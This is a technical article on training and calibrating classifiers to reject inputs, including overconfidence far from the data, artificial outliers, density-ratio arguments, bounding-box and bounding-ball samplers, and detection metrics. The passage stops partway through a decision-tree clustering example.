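# Sampling empty regions of input space to train and calibrate rejection in classifiers

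## Why a classifier needs to reject, and what an empty region is

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image or a row of measurements, and returns one of a fixed list of classes. Engineers usually build one by supervised learning, in which they collect examples, label each with its class, and fit the function to the labels. *Supervised Classification* (Loog, 2017) describes a two-class classifier as a division of the whole input space into two sets, and those sets include places where nobody collected an example. A classifier for cats and dogs will label a picture of an aeroplane "cat" or "dog", because it has no other output.

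A classifier rejects an input when it assigns it to none of its known classes. A system that can reject could hand the aeroplane to a person. One way to build such a system is to sample points from parts of the input space that hold no training data, label them "none of the classes", and use them to train the classifier to reject or to adjust how readily it rejects.

### Two clusters in a plane

Suppose there are two equally common classes, A and B, and each input is a point $(x_1, x_2)$. Examples of A scatter around $(-2, 0)$ and examples of B around $(2, 0)$, in both cases following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A linear softmax classifier gives each class a score that is a linear function of the input, here $s_A = -2x_1$ and $s_B = 2x_1$. The softmax function then turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

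$$P(B \mid x) = \frac{e^{s_B}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-4x_1}}$$

The formula gives the exact class probabilities for these two clusters, so none of the results below are due to a bad fit. The classifier's confidence is the larger of the two probabilities. The table lists it alongside the density of the data (how closely examples are packed around a point), given as a fraction of the density at the centre of a cluster.

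| Point | Position | Confidence | Relative density |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0) | between the clusters | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| (2, 0) | centre of B | 0.9997 | 1 |
| (10, 0) | far behind B | 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| (2, 10) | far above B | 0.9997 | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| (0, 10) | far above the midpoint | 0.50 | 5 × 10⁻²³ |

The classifier's confidence is 73% between the clusters, where examples are fairly common. Its confidence is higher at (10, 0) than at the centre of B, even though (10, 0) is eight standard deviations from the nearest centre and a billion training examples would almost surely include none near it. The score depends only on how far a point lies to the right of the boundary. The vertical coordinate is not in the formula, so (2, 10) gets the same confidence as (2, 0).

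### The same behaviour in neural networks

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very large family of deep networks behaves no better than a linear classifier far from the training data. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units computes a piecewise affine function. It divides the input space into finitely many convex regions with flat sides, and within region $l$ the vector of class scores is $f(x) = V^l x + a^l$, for some matrix $V^l$ and vector $a^l$.

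The theorem requires that no $V^l$ has two identical rows. Then for almost every input $x$ and every $\epsilon > 0$ there is a factor $\alpha > 0$ and a class $k$ such that, at the scaled input $\alpha x$,

$$\frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} \ge 1 - \epsilon,$$

and the left-hand side tends to 1 as $\alpha$ grows. The proof is short. Travel outwards from the origin through $x$. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the ray can leave each one only once, so from some point on it stays in a single region. There every class score grows linearly with $\alpha$, at a rate that the corresponding row of $V^l$ determines. The rows differ, so for almost every direction one class has strictly the fastest growth, its lead over the others increases without limit, and softmax turns an unlimited lead into a probability of 1. ("Almost every" leaves out the directions in which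 two classes tie for the lead.)

Hein and colleagues consider the condition on the rows very weak, and where it fails, the theorem still applies to points outside the affected region. The theorem covers convolutional and residual layers as well as average and max pooling. Dividing all scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, does not change the limit.

The serious restriction is that the input space must be unbounded. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so no image lies arbitrarily far away. To test how much this matters, Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by a growing factor until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network that classified handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and 8.1 for one that classified small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the permitted range.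 When the researchers projected them back into that range, the ordinary networks in the study still gave between 98.7% and 99.9% of them a confidence above 95%.

Radial basis function networks avoid this problem. Each class score is a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions centered on the training points. Far from all these points, every function is close to zero, so the scores are nearly equal and each of the $K$ classes gets a probability near $1/K$. Hein and colleagues also proved this, with an explicit distance beyond which it holds. They left open how to obtain the same guarantee for commonly used networks.

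### Ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection

The obvious remedy is to reject whenever confidence is low. Chow (1957) weighed errors, rejections and correct answers against one another as risks in the automatic recognition of printed characters, and *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* traces the cost-based model of rejection to his 1970 paper. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a rejection a penalty of $d$ and a correct answer none. If the most likely class has probability $p$, the average penalty for answering is $1 - p$, so rejecting is better exactly when $p < 1 - d$. With $d = 0.1$, the system rejects below 90% confidence. In the two-cluster plane, this removes a vertical strip about 1.1 units wide around the boundary.

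This rule is optimal for the problem it addresses, which is deciding between A and B when they overlap. It still accepts (10, 0). Bayes' rule shows why:

$$P(B \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid B)\,P(B)}{p(x \mid A)\,P(A) + p(x \mid B)\,P(B)}$$

At (10, 0), the density of class B is $e^{-32}$ of its peak and the density of class A is $e^{-72}$ of its peak. Both values are tiny, and either would show that the point is abnormal. Computing the class probabilities cancels the size of the densities and keeps only their ratio, $e^{40}$ to 1 in favour of B. The probabilities of A and B must also add up to 1, so they cannot represent "neither". Better training would not help, since the probabilities in this example are already exact.

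A classifier can reject an input for ambiguity or for novelty. Ambiguity rejection refuses an input because two or more known classes are about equally likely, and it needs the class probabilities $P(Y \mid X)$. Novelty rejection refuses an input because it is unlike the training data, and it needs some knowledge of the input density $P(X)$. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey, makes the same distinction, but its ambiguity category also includes regions where the model is too simple to represent the true relation. More training data can remove novelty by adding labelled examples where there were none, but it does not remove ambiguity where the classes themselves overlap.

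Laroui, Descombes and colleagues (2020) faced a novelty problem in *How to define a rejection class based on model learning?* They classified images of a fungus by how antifungal molecules changed its shape. Four kinds of change were known, but any new molecule might produce a fifth. Their training set contained only what biologists had observed so far. An expert had marked 638 further samples as belonging to none of the four classes.

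A confidence threshold makes two kinds of mistake when used to detect novelty. It rejects (0, 0), an ordinary input that is hard to classify, and it accepts (10, 0), which is novel. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that both mistakes persist in modern networks, because a network trained only to separate trucks from cars need not learn what separates either from a dog. The threshold does catch some novel inputs. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, found that these are roughly the ones that land closer to a decision boundary than nearly all of the training data. The point (0, 10) happens to be one of them. How often real novel inputs land this close to a boundary is an empirical question, and stating the answer requires a few more definitions.

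### What counts as empty

The density $p(x)$ of a distribution is the probability per unit of volume around $x$. An empty region is a part of the input space where the density of in-distribution data (data from the distribution that produced the training set) is zero or very low. The definition includes very low densities because the normal distribution has a positive density everywhere. If only points outside the support (loosely, the set of points where the density is above zero) counted as empty, no point in the two-cluster plane would qualify, not even one a million units away. The usual solution is to choose a cut-off $\lambda$ so that the density level set $\{x : p(x) > \lambda\}$ holds, say, 95% of the probability, and to treat points outside that set as empty. In the example, (10, 0) is empty. The midpoint (0, 0) is ambiguous but neither empty nor novel, because its density is about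 a quarter of the peak, which puts it inside the 95% level set.

Inputs from any distribution other than the training distribution are out-of-distribution, or OOD. Near-OOD inputs resemble the training data and far-OOD inputs do not. For a classifier of dog breeds, an unfamiliar breed would be near-OOD and a street map far-OOD. Being OOD and lying in an empty region often go together, but they are different properties. Inputs from an unfamiliar breed may fall among those from known breeds, and 5% of in-distribution inputs fall outside a 95% level set by construction.

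Low density also depends on how one chooses to describe the input. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, build their argument on the change-of-variables formula. Let an invertible function $f$ turn each input $x$ into a new description $z = f(x)$. The density $q$ of the new description is the old density divided by a stretch factor:

$$q(z) = \frac{p(x)}{|\det J(x)|}$$

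Here $J(x)$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of $f$ at $x$, and the size of its determinant measures how much $f$ stretches or squeezes space around $x$. For example, if a measurement between 0 and 1 has density $2x$, the value 0.05 has a density of only 0.1 and looks like an outlier. If we record the square of the measurement instead, the same object has the value 0.0025. The stretch factor at 0.05 is 0.1, so the new density is $0.1 / 0.1 = 1$, as it is everywhere else on the interval. The object no longer looks like an outlier, although squaring the measurement loses no information. Le Lan and Dinh show that one can even choose $f$ to reverse the ranking of points by density.

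They conclude that a density-based method relies on a prior assumption, usually unstated, about which representation is right. That seems correct, but it does not make emptiness arbitrary. A region with a density of exactly zero still has zero density after any smooth invertible change of representation, since zero divided by the stretch factor is zero. Only the "very low" part of the definition depends on the representation.

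A representation that discards information can make unfamiliar inputs harder to reject. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. In the network's feature space (the space of its internal representations, usually those of the last hidden layer), the dogs overlapped heavily with the cats. Inputs from an empty region of pixel space can therefore land in an occupied region of feature space. A method that measures distance from the training features was barely better than guessing at detecting the dogs.

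Finally, we can only estimate the density from a sample. If a region holds 1% of the probability, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 training examples falls in it. With 1,000 examples, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. Some apparent gaps in a small dataset are therefore regions where genuine inputs occur but none were collected, and a point placed there as a negative example would have the wrong label. Steinbuss and Böhm (2020), in *Generating Artificial Outliers in the Absence of Genuine Ones*, state that every method in their survey assumes there are enough genuine data for a gap in the sample to reflect a gap in the distribution.

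### Artificial outliers and their two uses

Novelty rejection would be an ordinary classification problem if examples of novel inputs were available. Usually there are none, or there are a few of one kind and none of another. An artificial outlier is a generated point used as a negative example in place of real novel inputs. Researchers also call these points virtual, synthetic or pseudo outliers, and Steinbuss and Böhm found that the terms vary by field.

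Artificial outliers have two main uses. The first is to train the rejector. Any standard learning algorithm can fit a boundary between the genuine data and the artificial outliers by treating them as two classes. In a neural network, the outliers can train an extra output for the reject class, or a confidence loss can push the known classes towards equal probability on the outliers. The second use is tuning. A one-class classifier learns an enclosure around the genuine data alone, but its settings determine how tight the enclosure is, and without negative examples one cannot estimate how many novel inputs a given setting would let through. Artificial outliers can be used to make that estimate and to choose a rejection threshold. Steinbuss and Böhm compared the two uses experimentally and found that neither gave clearly better detection.

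In both uses, the position of the points matters. Steinbuss and Böhm compare two outliers, one far from all the data and one just outside its edge. The distant one is trivial to classify and may pull the boundary away from the data, while the close one helps determine where the boundary should run. Hendrickx and colleagues warn that generated outliers can also introduce unintended bias.

### Measuring a rejector

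Most rejectors give each input an outlier score, which is higher for inputs that look more novel, and reject inputs whose score exceeds a threshold. Suppose 20 in-distribution test inputs get the scores 1, 2, 3, ..., 20, and five OOD inputs get 10.5, 18.5, 22, 25 and 30.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random in-distribution input. It doesn't depend on a threshold. Here, the 5 OOD inputs and 20 in-distribution inputs form 100 pairs. The OOD input with a score of 10.5 scores higher than 10 of the in-distribution inputs, the one with 18.5 scores higher than 18, and the other three score higher than all 20. The OOD input therefore has the higher score in 88 of the 100 pairs, and the AUROC is 0.88. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

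FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% acceptance, fixes a threshold. It is the share of OOD inputs that the system accepts when it accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. A threshold of 19.5 lets in 19 of the 20, and with them two of the five OOD inputs, so FPR95 is 40%. (The "positive" decision in the name is acceptance.)

The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, is the correlation between the predicted and the true labels at a given threshold. At 19.5 the system correctly rejects three inputs, wrongly rejects one, wrongly accepts two and correctly accepts 19:

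$$\text{MCC} = \frac{3 \cdot 19 - 1 \cdot 2}{\sqrt{(3+1)(3+2)(19+1)(19+2)}} \approx 0.60$$

An MCC of 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Accuracy would be 88%, which is less impressive than it sounds, because a system that never rejects anything would score 80% on the same data and, by convention, have an MCC of 0. Unlike AUROC and FPR95, MCC changes with the proportion of OOD inputs. With ten times as many OOD inputs and the same scores, it drops to 0.50.

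A classifier can have a fairly high AUROC and still have a high FPR95. In experiments by Hein and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, with confidence as the only signal, had an AUROC of 0.85 against photographs of house numbers. At the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, it also accepted 78% of the house numbers. As expected, near-OOD inputs were harder to detect than far-OOD ones. The digit network had an AUROC of 0.996 against greyscale photographs, which are far-OOD for it, and 0.883 against handwritten letters, which are near-OOD.

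These figures are much better than the two-cluster example would suggest. Pearce and colleagues report that plain softmax confidence reaches an AUROC of 75% to 99% across common image benchmarks, and that methods designed to capture this kind of uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 points. They attribute this to the deep network acting as a filter for the features that distinguish its classes. An unfamiliar image contains few of those features, or contains them in odd combinations, so its internal activations tend to be weak or unusual, and both tend to lower the confidence. When they measured what caused the remaining failures, excessive confidence far from the data accounted for less than overlap, in which unfamiliar images land among the training images in the network's last layer. Their benchmarks contain no adversarial inputs and no pixel values outside the normal range, so the result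 does not contradict the theorem. It suggests that, at least for images, empty regions far from the data, like the one around (10, 0), are the smaller part of the problem, and that artificial outliers are more useful close to the data.

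## Uniform sampling and what a classifier learns from it

The simplest way to make artificial outliers is to draw points uniformly from a region that contains the whole training set and label them "outlier". An ordinary classifier is then trained to separate them from the real examples. Some of the points land in the middle of a cluster, where the label is wrong, and many land so far from the data that the classifier learns little from them. The method still has an exact justification, because a short calculation gives the function that an ideal classifier learns from this mixture. The result also helps in choosing how many points to draw and from what region.

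### The density-ratio identity

Mix $n$ real points from a density $p$ with $m$ artificial outliers from a reference distribution with density $u$. In a small volume around $x$, the expected numbers of real and artificial points are proportional to $n\,p(x)$ and $m\,u(x)$. The probability that a point at $x$ is real is therefore

$$P(\text{real} \mid x) = \frac{n\,p(x)}{n\,p(x) + m\,u(x)}$$

An ideal classifier, with enough data and enough flexibility, outputs exactly this probability. It answers "real" when the probability is above one half, which happens when

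$$\frac{p(x)}{u(x)} > \frac{m}{n}$$

If $u$ is uniform, it is constant over the sampled region, so the boundary follows a contour of $p$ and the accepted set is a density level set. The ideal classifier still accepts the region inside a cluster that contains artificial outliers, as long as real points outnumber them there.

One can also solve the identity for $p$:

$$p(x) = \frac{m}{n}\,u(x)\,\frac{P(\text{real} \mid x)}{1 - P(\text{real} \mid x)}$$

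Since $u$, $m$ and $n$ are known, a classifier that outputs good probabilities is also a density estimator. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman (2009) present this method in the textbook chapter *Unsupervised Learning*, under the heading "Unsupervised as Supervised Learning", and say it seems to have been statistics folklore for some time. They scattered 200 uniform points over a rectangle around 200 data points and fitted a logistic regression with flexible curved terms. The contours of its output roughly matched the density of the data. El-Yaniv and Nisenson (2010), in *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification*, trace the decision rule to a 1975 paper by Minter, who weighed one class of interest against a class of "others".

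The identity describes an ideal classifier, which a real one only approximates. In *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) write $h$ for the density of the data relative to the reference distribution (the ratio $p/u$ above) and $\rho$ for the chosen level, which equals $m/n$ when every point has the same weight. They proved that the error rate of a sequence of classifiers on the mixed sample approaches the lowest achievable rate if and only if the regions they accept converge to the true level set $\{h > \rho\}$. Convergence here means that the probability of the places where the two disagree, measured under the reference distribution, goes to zero.

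This equivalence is useful because the true level set is unknown, so nobody can measure the disagreement directly. Steinwart and colleagues strongly believe that no method can estimate it with guaranteed accuracy from real data alone. The error rate on a held-out mixture of real and artificial points is easy to estimate, so one can use it to compare two detectors instead. They also showed that a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that seeks a boundary with a wide margin, reaches the lowest achievable error in the limit when it uses a sufficiently flexible kernel and as many artificial points as real ones. The guarantee holds only if the artificial points come from the stated reference distribution and the classifier's weights match the chosen level. They warn that other sampling plans may perform badly.

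In experiments by Steinwart and colleagues, this SVM did well but was not always the best method. For a network-security test, they summarised 16 months of one computer's outgoing traffic as 11,664 hourly records of 12 features each. The SVM with artificial outliers and a mixture of Gaussian densities did about equally well, and both had much lower error at nearly all levels than a one-class SVM, which learns from the real data alone. Error was measured against a uniform reference distribution, which the one-class SVM never uses, and they concede that this may penalise it. On two synthetic 10-dimensional datasets designed to be roughly Gaussian, models that assume Gaussian densities did best. Steinbuss and Böhm conclude that if the density of normal data is easy to estimate, estimating it directly may be better than generating outliers.

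### "Relative to the reference distribution"

The classifier learns the ratio $p/u$, so the choice of $u$ is part of the definition of an outlier. Le Lan and Dinh object that low density depends on how one describes the input, but the stretch factor in their formula divides both $p$ and $u$, so it cancels in the ratio.

The earlier measurement between 0 and 1 has density $2x$. If the reference density $u$ is uniform on the same interval, the ratio of data density to reference density at 0.05 is $0.1/1 = 0.1$. Squaring the measurement changes the data density at the corresponding point to 1 and the reference density to 10, so the ratio is still 0.1. Drawing new uniform points on the squared scale instead gives a ratio of 1 and a different verdict. The result therefore still depends on the representation, but the sampler now makes that choice explicit.

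The reference distribution need not be uniform, and according to Hastie and colleagues, it should depend on which departures are of interest. To look for broken relationships between measurements, for instance, one can shuffle each column of the dataset independently. The artificial points then have realistic individual values in unrealistic combinations, and the classifier can separate them from the real data only by learning how the columns depend on one another.

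### The number of artificial outliers

Let the data follow a standard normal distribution in one dimension, and draw the artificial outliers uniformly from the interval $[-5, 5]$, so that their density is $u = 0.1$. With equal numbers of real and artificial points, the ideal classifier's boundary lies where the normal density falls to 0.1, at about $\pm 1.66$, and it rejects 9.6% of the real data. With ten real points for every artificial one, the boundary lies where the normal density falls to 0.01, at about $\pm 2.72$, and the classifier rejects only 0.7% of the real data.

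| Artificial outliers per real point | Boundary | Real data rejected | Artificial outliers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | ±3.46 | 0.05% | 69% |
| 0.1 | ±2.72 | 0.7% | 54% |
| 1 | ±1.66 | 9.6% | 33% |
| 2 | ±1.18 | 24% | 24% |
| 4 | none | 100% | 0% |

In the last row, the classifier rejects everything. The normal density peaks at 0.399, so with four artificial outliers per real point, the outliers outnumber the real points even at the centre of the data. Rejecting everything is therefore the correct result for this mixture, not a training failure.

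The size of the sampled region has the same kind of effect. If the region has volume $V$, then $u = 1/V$ and the boundary is where

$$p(x) = \frac{m}{n\,V}$$

Stretching the interval to $[-10, 10]$ while keeping the numbers of real and uniform points equal moves the boundary from 1.66 to 2.04 and reduces the share of real data that is rejected from 9.6% to 4.2%. A wider margin around the data therefore makes the classifier more permissive, as does using fewer uniform points.

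So the number of artificial outliers is a modelling choice that fixes how common outliers are assumed to be. Steinbuss and Böhm are surprised that many inventors of sampling methods do not discuss it. One way to separate this choice from the size of the sample is to weight the points. Hastie and colleagues give the real and the artificial sample equal total weight, so the boundary stays at $p = u$ however many artificial points they draw. They still recommend at least as many artificial points as real ones, which at least doubles the computation needed for training. The SVM of Steinwart and colleagues averages the errors within each sample and then weights the two averages according to $\rho$.

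The second way is to move the cut-off. $P(\text{real} \mid x)$ increases with $p/u$, so any cut-off on it selects a level set. With equal numbers of points in the example, accepting every input with $P(\text{real} \mid x)$ above $1/11$ gives the boundary at $\pm 2.72$ again. El-Yaniv and Nisenson instead fix the largest acceptable share of rejected real data in advance and look for the level set that meets it. The number of uniform points still matters after either correction, because a classifier with limited data fits the ratio best where it has plenty of both real and uniform points.

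### Several known classes and a reject class

With $K$ known classes, the artificial outliers become class $K+1$, the reject class. If the training set holds $n_k$ examples of class $k$ with density $p_k$, the same counting argument gives

$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{n_k\,p_k(x)}{\sum_j n_j\,p_j(x) + m\,u(x)}, \qquad P(\text{reject} \mid x) = \frac{m\,u(x)}{\sum_j n_j\,p_j(x) + m\,u(x)}$$

The ratio between any two known classes does not involve $m$ or $u$, so adding a reject class to an ideal classifier leaves the comparison between A and B unchanged. The total density of the known classes cancels out of ordinary class probabilities, but the reject class restores this information by comparing that total with the density of the uniform samples.

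A classifier can use these outputs to reject an input either when $P(\text{reject} \mid x)$ exceeds one half or when the reject class has the highest probability, and the two rules can disagree. For the two clusters at $(-2, 0)$ and $(2, 0)$, suppose there are as many artificial outliers as real points, and the outliers are spread uniformly over a box from −5 to 5 horizontally and −3 to 3 vertically. At the midpoint $(0, 0)$, the probabilities are 28% for A, 28% for B and 44% for the reject class. The first rule accepts a point there because it is more likely to be real than artificial. The second rule rejects it because A and B share the remaining 56%. The second rule therefore mixes some ambiguity rejection into what was meant to be novelty rejection, and the effect can grow with the number of classes that overlap at a point.

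A second problem is that the same box excludes the point $(10, 0)$, which a plain classifier assigns to B with near certainty. There $u = 0$ while $p$ is tiny but positive, so even an ideal classifier with a reject class would assign the point to B. A real classifier has no training examples near $(10, 0)$, so its output there depends on how it extrapolates. Widening the box to run from −11 to 11 in both directions brings the point inside and raises the reject probability there to practically 100%. However, the reject probability at the midpoint drops to 9%, because the same number of artificial points now covers eight times the area. Using a separate rule to reject every input outside the box takes less computation and works at any distance.

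### Boxes, balls and rings

**Bounding box.** Steinbuss and Böhm found that a uniform distribution over a box is the most common choice in the literature. The sampler finds the minimum and maximum of each measurement in the training set. Some researchers use these as the limits of the box, and others extend them by 10% or 20%. The sampler then draws each coordinate independently and uniformly between its limits.

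**Latin hypercube.** Independent draws leave accidental clumps and holes. Latin hypercube sampling, which Steinbuss and Böhm borrowed from experimental design, spreads the points more evenly. To draw $m$ points, the sampler divides the range of each measurement into $m$ equal intervals and shuffles the interval numbers separately for each measurement. The first number in every shuffled list gives the cell for the first point, the second number gives the cell for the second point, and so on. The sampler then draws each point uniformly within its cell. For example, if three points in the plane get the column numbers 2, 3, 1 and the row numbers 1, 3, 2, every column and every row holds exactly one point. Each point on its own is still uniform over the box, so the ideal boundary does not move. However, the points are spread evenly only along each measurement separately. In 10 dimensions, 1,000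 points occupy 1,000 of $10^{30}$ cells. Steinbuss and Böhm got detection about as good with this sampler as with methods designed for outliers.

**Bounding ball.** A box has corners, and real data seldom fill them. Tax and Duin (2001), in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, therefore sampled from a ball. To find it, they looked for the centre $a$ and radius $R$ that minimise

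$$R^2 + C \sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x_i - a\|^2 \le R^2 + \xi_i, \quad \xi_i \ge 0$$

Here $\xi_i$ measures how far example $i$ sticks out of the ball, and a large $C$ makes that expensive. Drawing uniformly from a ball in $d$ dimensions takes a little care, and their recipe has five steps:

1. Draw a vector $x$ from the standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions. All directions are equally likely.
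2. Compute its squared length $r^2$, which follows a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom.
3. Apply the cumulative distribution function of that chi-squared distribution to $r^2$. The result, $v$, is uniform between 0 and 1.
4. Take $v^{1/d}$ as the new length.
5. Rescale $x$ to the new length. Multiplying by $R$ and adding $a$ then moves the point into the bounding ball.

Step 4 is needed because the part of a unit ball within radius $r$ of the centre holds a fraction $r^d$ of the volume. (The paper prints the exponent as $2/d$. In the plane, that would put half of the points in the central quarter of the area.)

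Tax and Duin wanted these points mainly for tuning a one-class classifier, but they list several conditions for training on the points directly. There must be enough points to surround the data in every direction. The classifier must draw a closed boundary, so that it rejects remote inputs, and it must tolerate the overlap between the two samples and the large imbalance in their sizes.

**Boxes with a hole.** HALCON, a commercial library for machine vision, takes a different approach and keeps the artificial outliers away from the data. MVTec, the company behind it, describes the procedure in *How to use rejection classes in MVTec HALCON*. The user creates a small neural network with one class more than the data contain, and HALCON generates the training points for the extra class by one of three strategies:

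- `hyperbox_around_all_classes` computes one bounding box for the whole training set and generates points outside it.
- `hyperbox_around_each_class` computes a separate box for each class, so the gaps between classes also receive points.
- `hyperbox_ring_around_each_class` also uses separate boxes but confines the points to a ring around each one.

`hyperbox_tolerance` controls how close the generated points may come to the boxes, and a smaller value gives a tighter decision boundary. `rejection_sample_factor` controls the number of generated points. Training time grows linearly with the total number of real and generated samples.

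With these strategies, $u = 0$ inside the boxes, so by the identity the ideal classifier never rejects anything there. Just outside the boxes, $p$ is close to zero, so it rejects nearly everything. The boundary therefore follows the box instead of a density contour, and the number of points matters much less than it does for a sampler that overlaps the data. If two clusters lie far apart, a single box around both leaves the whole gap between them without artificial outliers. Even a box around one class contains empty corners, and how much that matters depends on the number of dimensions.

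### The cost of dimension

Suppose the data fill a ball and the sampler uses the smallest cube around it. The ball's share of the cube is

$$\frac{\pi^{d/2}}{2^d\,\Gamma(d/2 + 1)}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial.

| Dimensions | Share of the cube inside the ball | Uniform points needed per point in the ball |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 1.3 |
| 3 | 52% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 16% | 6 |
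| 10 | 0.25% | 400 |
| 20 | 0.0000025% | 41 million |

In 20 dimensions, about 2.5 of every 100 million uniform points fall inside the ball, and the rest fall in the cube's corners. Adding a margin to the cube shrinks the fraction inside the ball further, since lengthening the edges by 10% multiplies the cube's volume by $1.1^d$, which is 2.6 in 10 dimensions and 6.7 in 20.

The identity still holds in 20 dimensions, but it selects a different level set. For a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, a box from −5 to 5 in each direction, and equal numbers of real and artificial points, the ideal classifier rejects 9.6% of the real data in one dimension, 0.2% in 10 and 0.004% in 20. Restoring the 9.6% rate by adding points would take about 320 artificial outliers per real point in 10 dimensions and about 650,000 in 20. Moving the cut-off requires no extra points, but it helps only if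 the classifier has learned the ratio $p/u$ accurately near the new boundary, where there are hardly any artificial points. A flexible classifier can separate the two samples perfectly with many different boundaries, some tight and some very loose.

Tax and Duin had this problem with photographs of textures. They trained a one-class classifier to enclose 400 patches of one texture, and used 100,000 artificial outliers to decide how tight the enclosure should be. With 160 features per patch, essentially none of the artificial outliers fell inside the enclosure. Shrinking it would therefore have excluded almost no more of them, and the classifier accepted 42% of the patches from a different texture. With 12 features, 5% of the artificial outliers fell inside, and the classifier accepted 16% of the patches from the other texture.

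The shape of the sampled region mattered too. When Tax and Duin repeated the 12-feature experiment with a box instead of a ball, only 0.01% of the artificial outliers fell inside the enclosure, and the classifier accepted 51% of the foreign patches. The comparison slightly overstates the ball's advantage, because the tighter enclosure obtained with the ball also rejected 6.5% of the genuine texture, against 1.6% with the box. In a separate test, they generated points around images of the handwritten digit 3, in a space of about 30 dimensions, and turned them back into pictures. Pictures from the box had backgrounds in very different shades of grey, while those from the ball had dark backgrounds like the real images.

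A bounding ball fits well only when the data spread equally in all directions. In 20 dimensions, if the data spread half as far in 19 directions as in the remaining one, they fill about two millionths of the ball's volume.

### The case for uniform negatives

*Interpretable, Multidimensional, Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Negative Sampling* (Sipple, 2020) treats the same arithmetic as an advantage. The goal was to detect failing devices in office buildings from measurements such as temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide level. Labelled failures were scarce, and new kinds of failure could appear. The method draws negatives uniformly from a box that extends a small distance $\delta$ beyond the observed range of each measurement. It then trains a random forest (many decision trees whose outputs are combined) or a neural network to separate these negatives from the observed data.

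Earlier methods, some of them modelled on how the immune system distinguishes the body's own cells from intruders, took pains to avoid placing negatives among normal data. Sipple argues that this is expensive in many dimensions and also unnecessary. Suppose the normal data fill a whole box with edges $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_D$, which he treats as the worst case. A uniform negative then lands among them with probability

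$$\prod_{i=1}^{D} \frac{\Delta_i}{\Delta_i + 2\delta}$$

Every factor is below 1, so the share of wrong labels shrinks towards zero as dimensions are added. (The paper prints the ratio upside down, but the argument works only with the ratio as given here.) If the margin on each side is 5% of the range, the share is at most 39% in 10 dimensions, 15% in 20 and 0.007% in 100. It is usually far lower, because normal data rarely fill a box.

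Sipple also requires enough negatives per observed point to outweigh the few real anomalies hidden in the observed data, but not so many that they swamp the normal data. Swamping can happen in low dimensions, as in the last row of the one-dimensional example. The observed data must also cover every normal mode of operation, which for climate control means all hours of the day and all days of the week.

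He reports that negative sampling, with either kind of classifier, had a significantly higher AUROC than state-of-the-art alternatives, both on benchmark datasets and on data from real climate-control devices. The neural-network version then went into service to predict failures in real time on more than 15,000 climate-control devices and power meters in 145 office buildings in the San Francisco Bay Area. It also uses a technique called integrated gradients to indicate which measurements contributed most to each alarm, so a technician knows where to look. Use on this scale suggests that the alarms were useful, but it does not show how many failures went undetected.

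Sipple's formula shows that the labels are nearly always right, but not that the boundary will be tight, and the volume arithmetic gives reason to doubt that it will be. His thermostat example suggests why the method can work anyway. A thermostat reports the actual temperature and the setpoint, the temperature it is trying to reach. Suppose both range from 16 to 26 degrees and normally stay within one degree of each other. Normal pairs then fill 19% of the square of possible pairs, and the other 81% of uniform negatives are mismatched pairs, which a broken heater would produce. HALCON's box strategies would place no negatives in the mismatched region, since it lies inside the bounding box. Adding unrelated measurements does not change the 19%, provided the classifier can learn to ignore them.

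The advantage shrinks when there are many such relationships. With ten independent pairs, a uniform negative typically breaks about eight, and only about three negatives in a million break exactly one, so a device with a single fault resembles almost none of the negatives in the training set. The classifier may still reject that device if it has learned to treat each mismatch as separate evidence, but it can fit the labels without learning this.

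## Separating empty regions from clusters and sampling near their edges

A uniform sampler uses only the outer limits of the data, so in many dimensions nearly all of its points land where a classifier learns little from them. A sampler can do better if it first identifies the empty regions, or if it starts from real data points and moves them a short distance.

### Cutting space into dense and empty boxes

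A decision tree classifies an input by applying a series of tests to single measurements, such as "is $x_1$ below 3?", each of which splits a box-shaped region of the input space in two. In *Clustering Through Decision Tree Construction*, Liu, Xia and Yu (2000) used such a tree to find clusters. Their method, CLTree, labels every real data point Y and assumes that the same space is also filled with uniformly spread points labelled N. A tree that separates Y from N then also separates dense regions from empty ones.

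The algorithm can compute the number of N points in a box from the lengths of its sides, without generating the points. For example, a box with 30% of the total volume would hold about 30% of them.

Suppose a 10 × 10 square contains 100 imaginary points and 100 genuine ones, with 60 of the genuine points spread evenly over the strip $0 < x_1 < 3$ and 40 over the strip $7 < x_1 < 10$. An ordinary decision tree makes the cut that most reduces entropy, which measures how mixed the labels are. Entropy is 0 for a single label and 1 bit for an even mixture, as in the square before the first cut.

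| Cut at $x_1$ = | Left side | Right side | Reduction in entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 30 Y, 15 N | 70 Y, 85 N | 0.024 |
| 3 | 60 Y, 30 N | 40 Y, 70 N | 0.067 |
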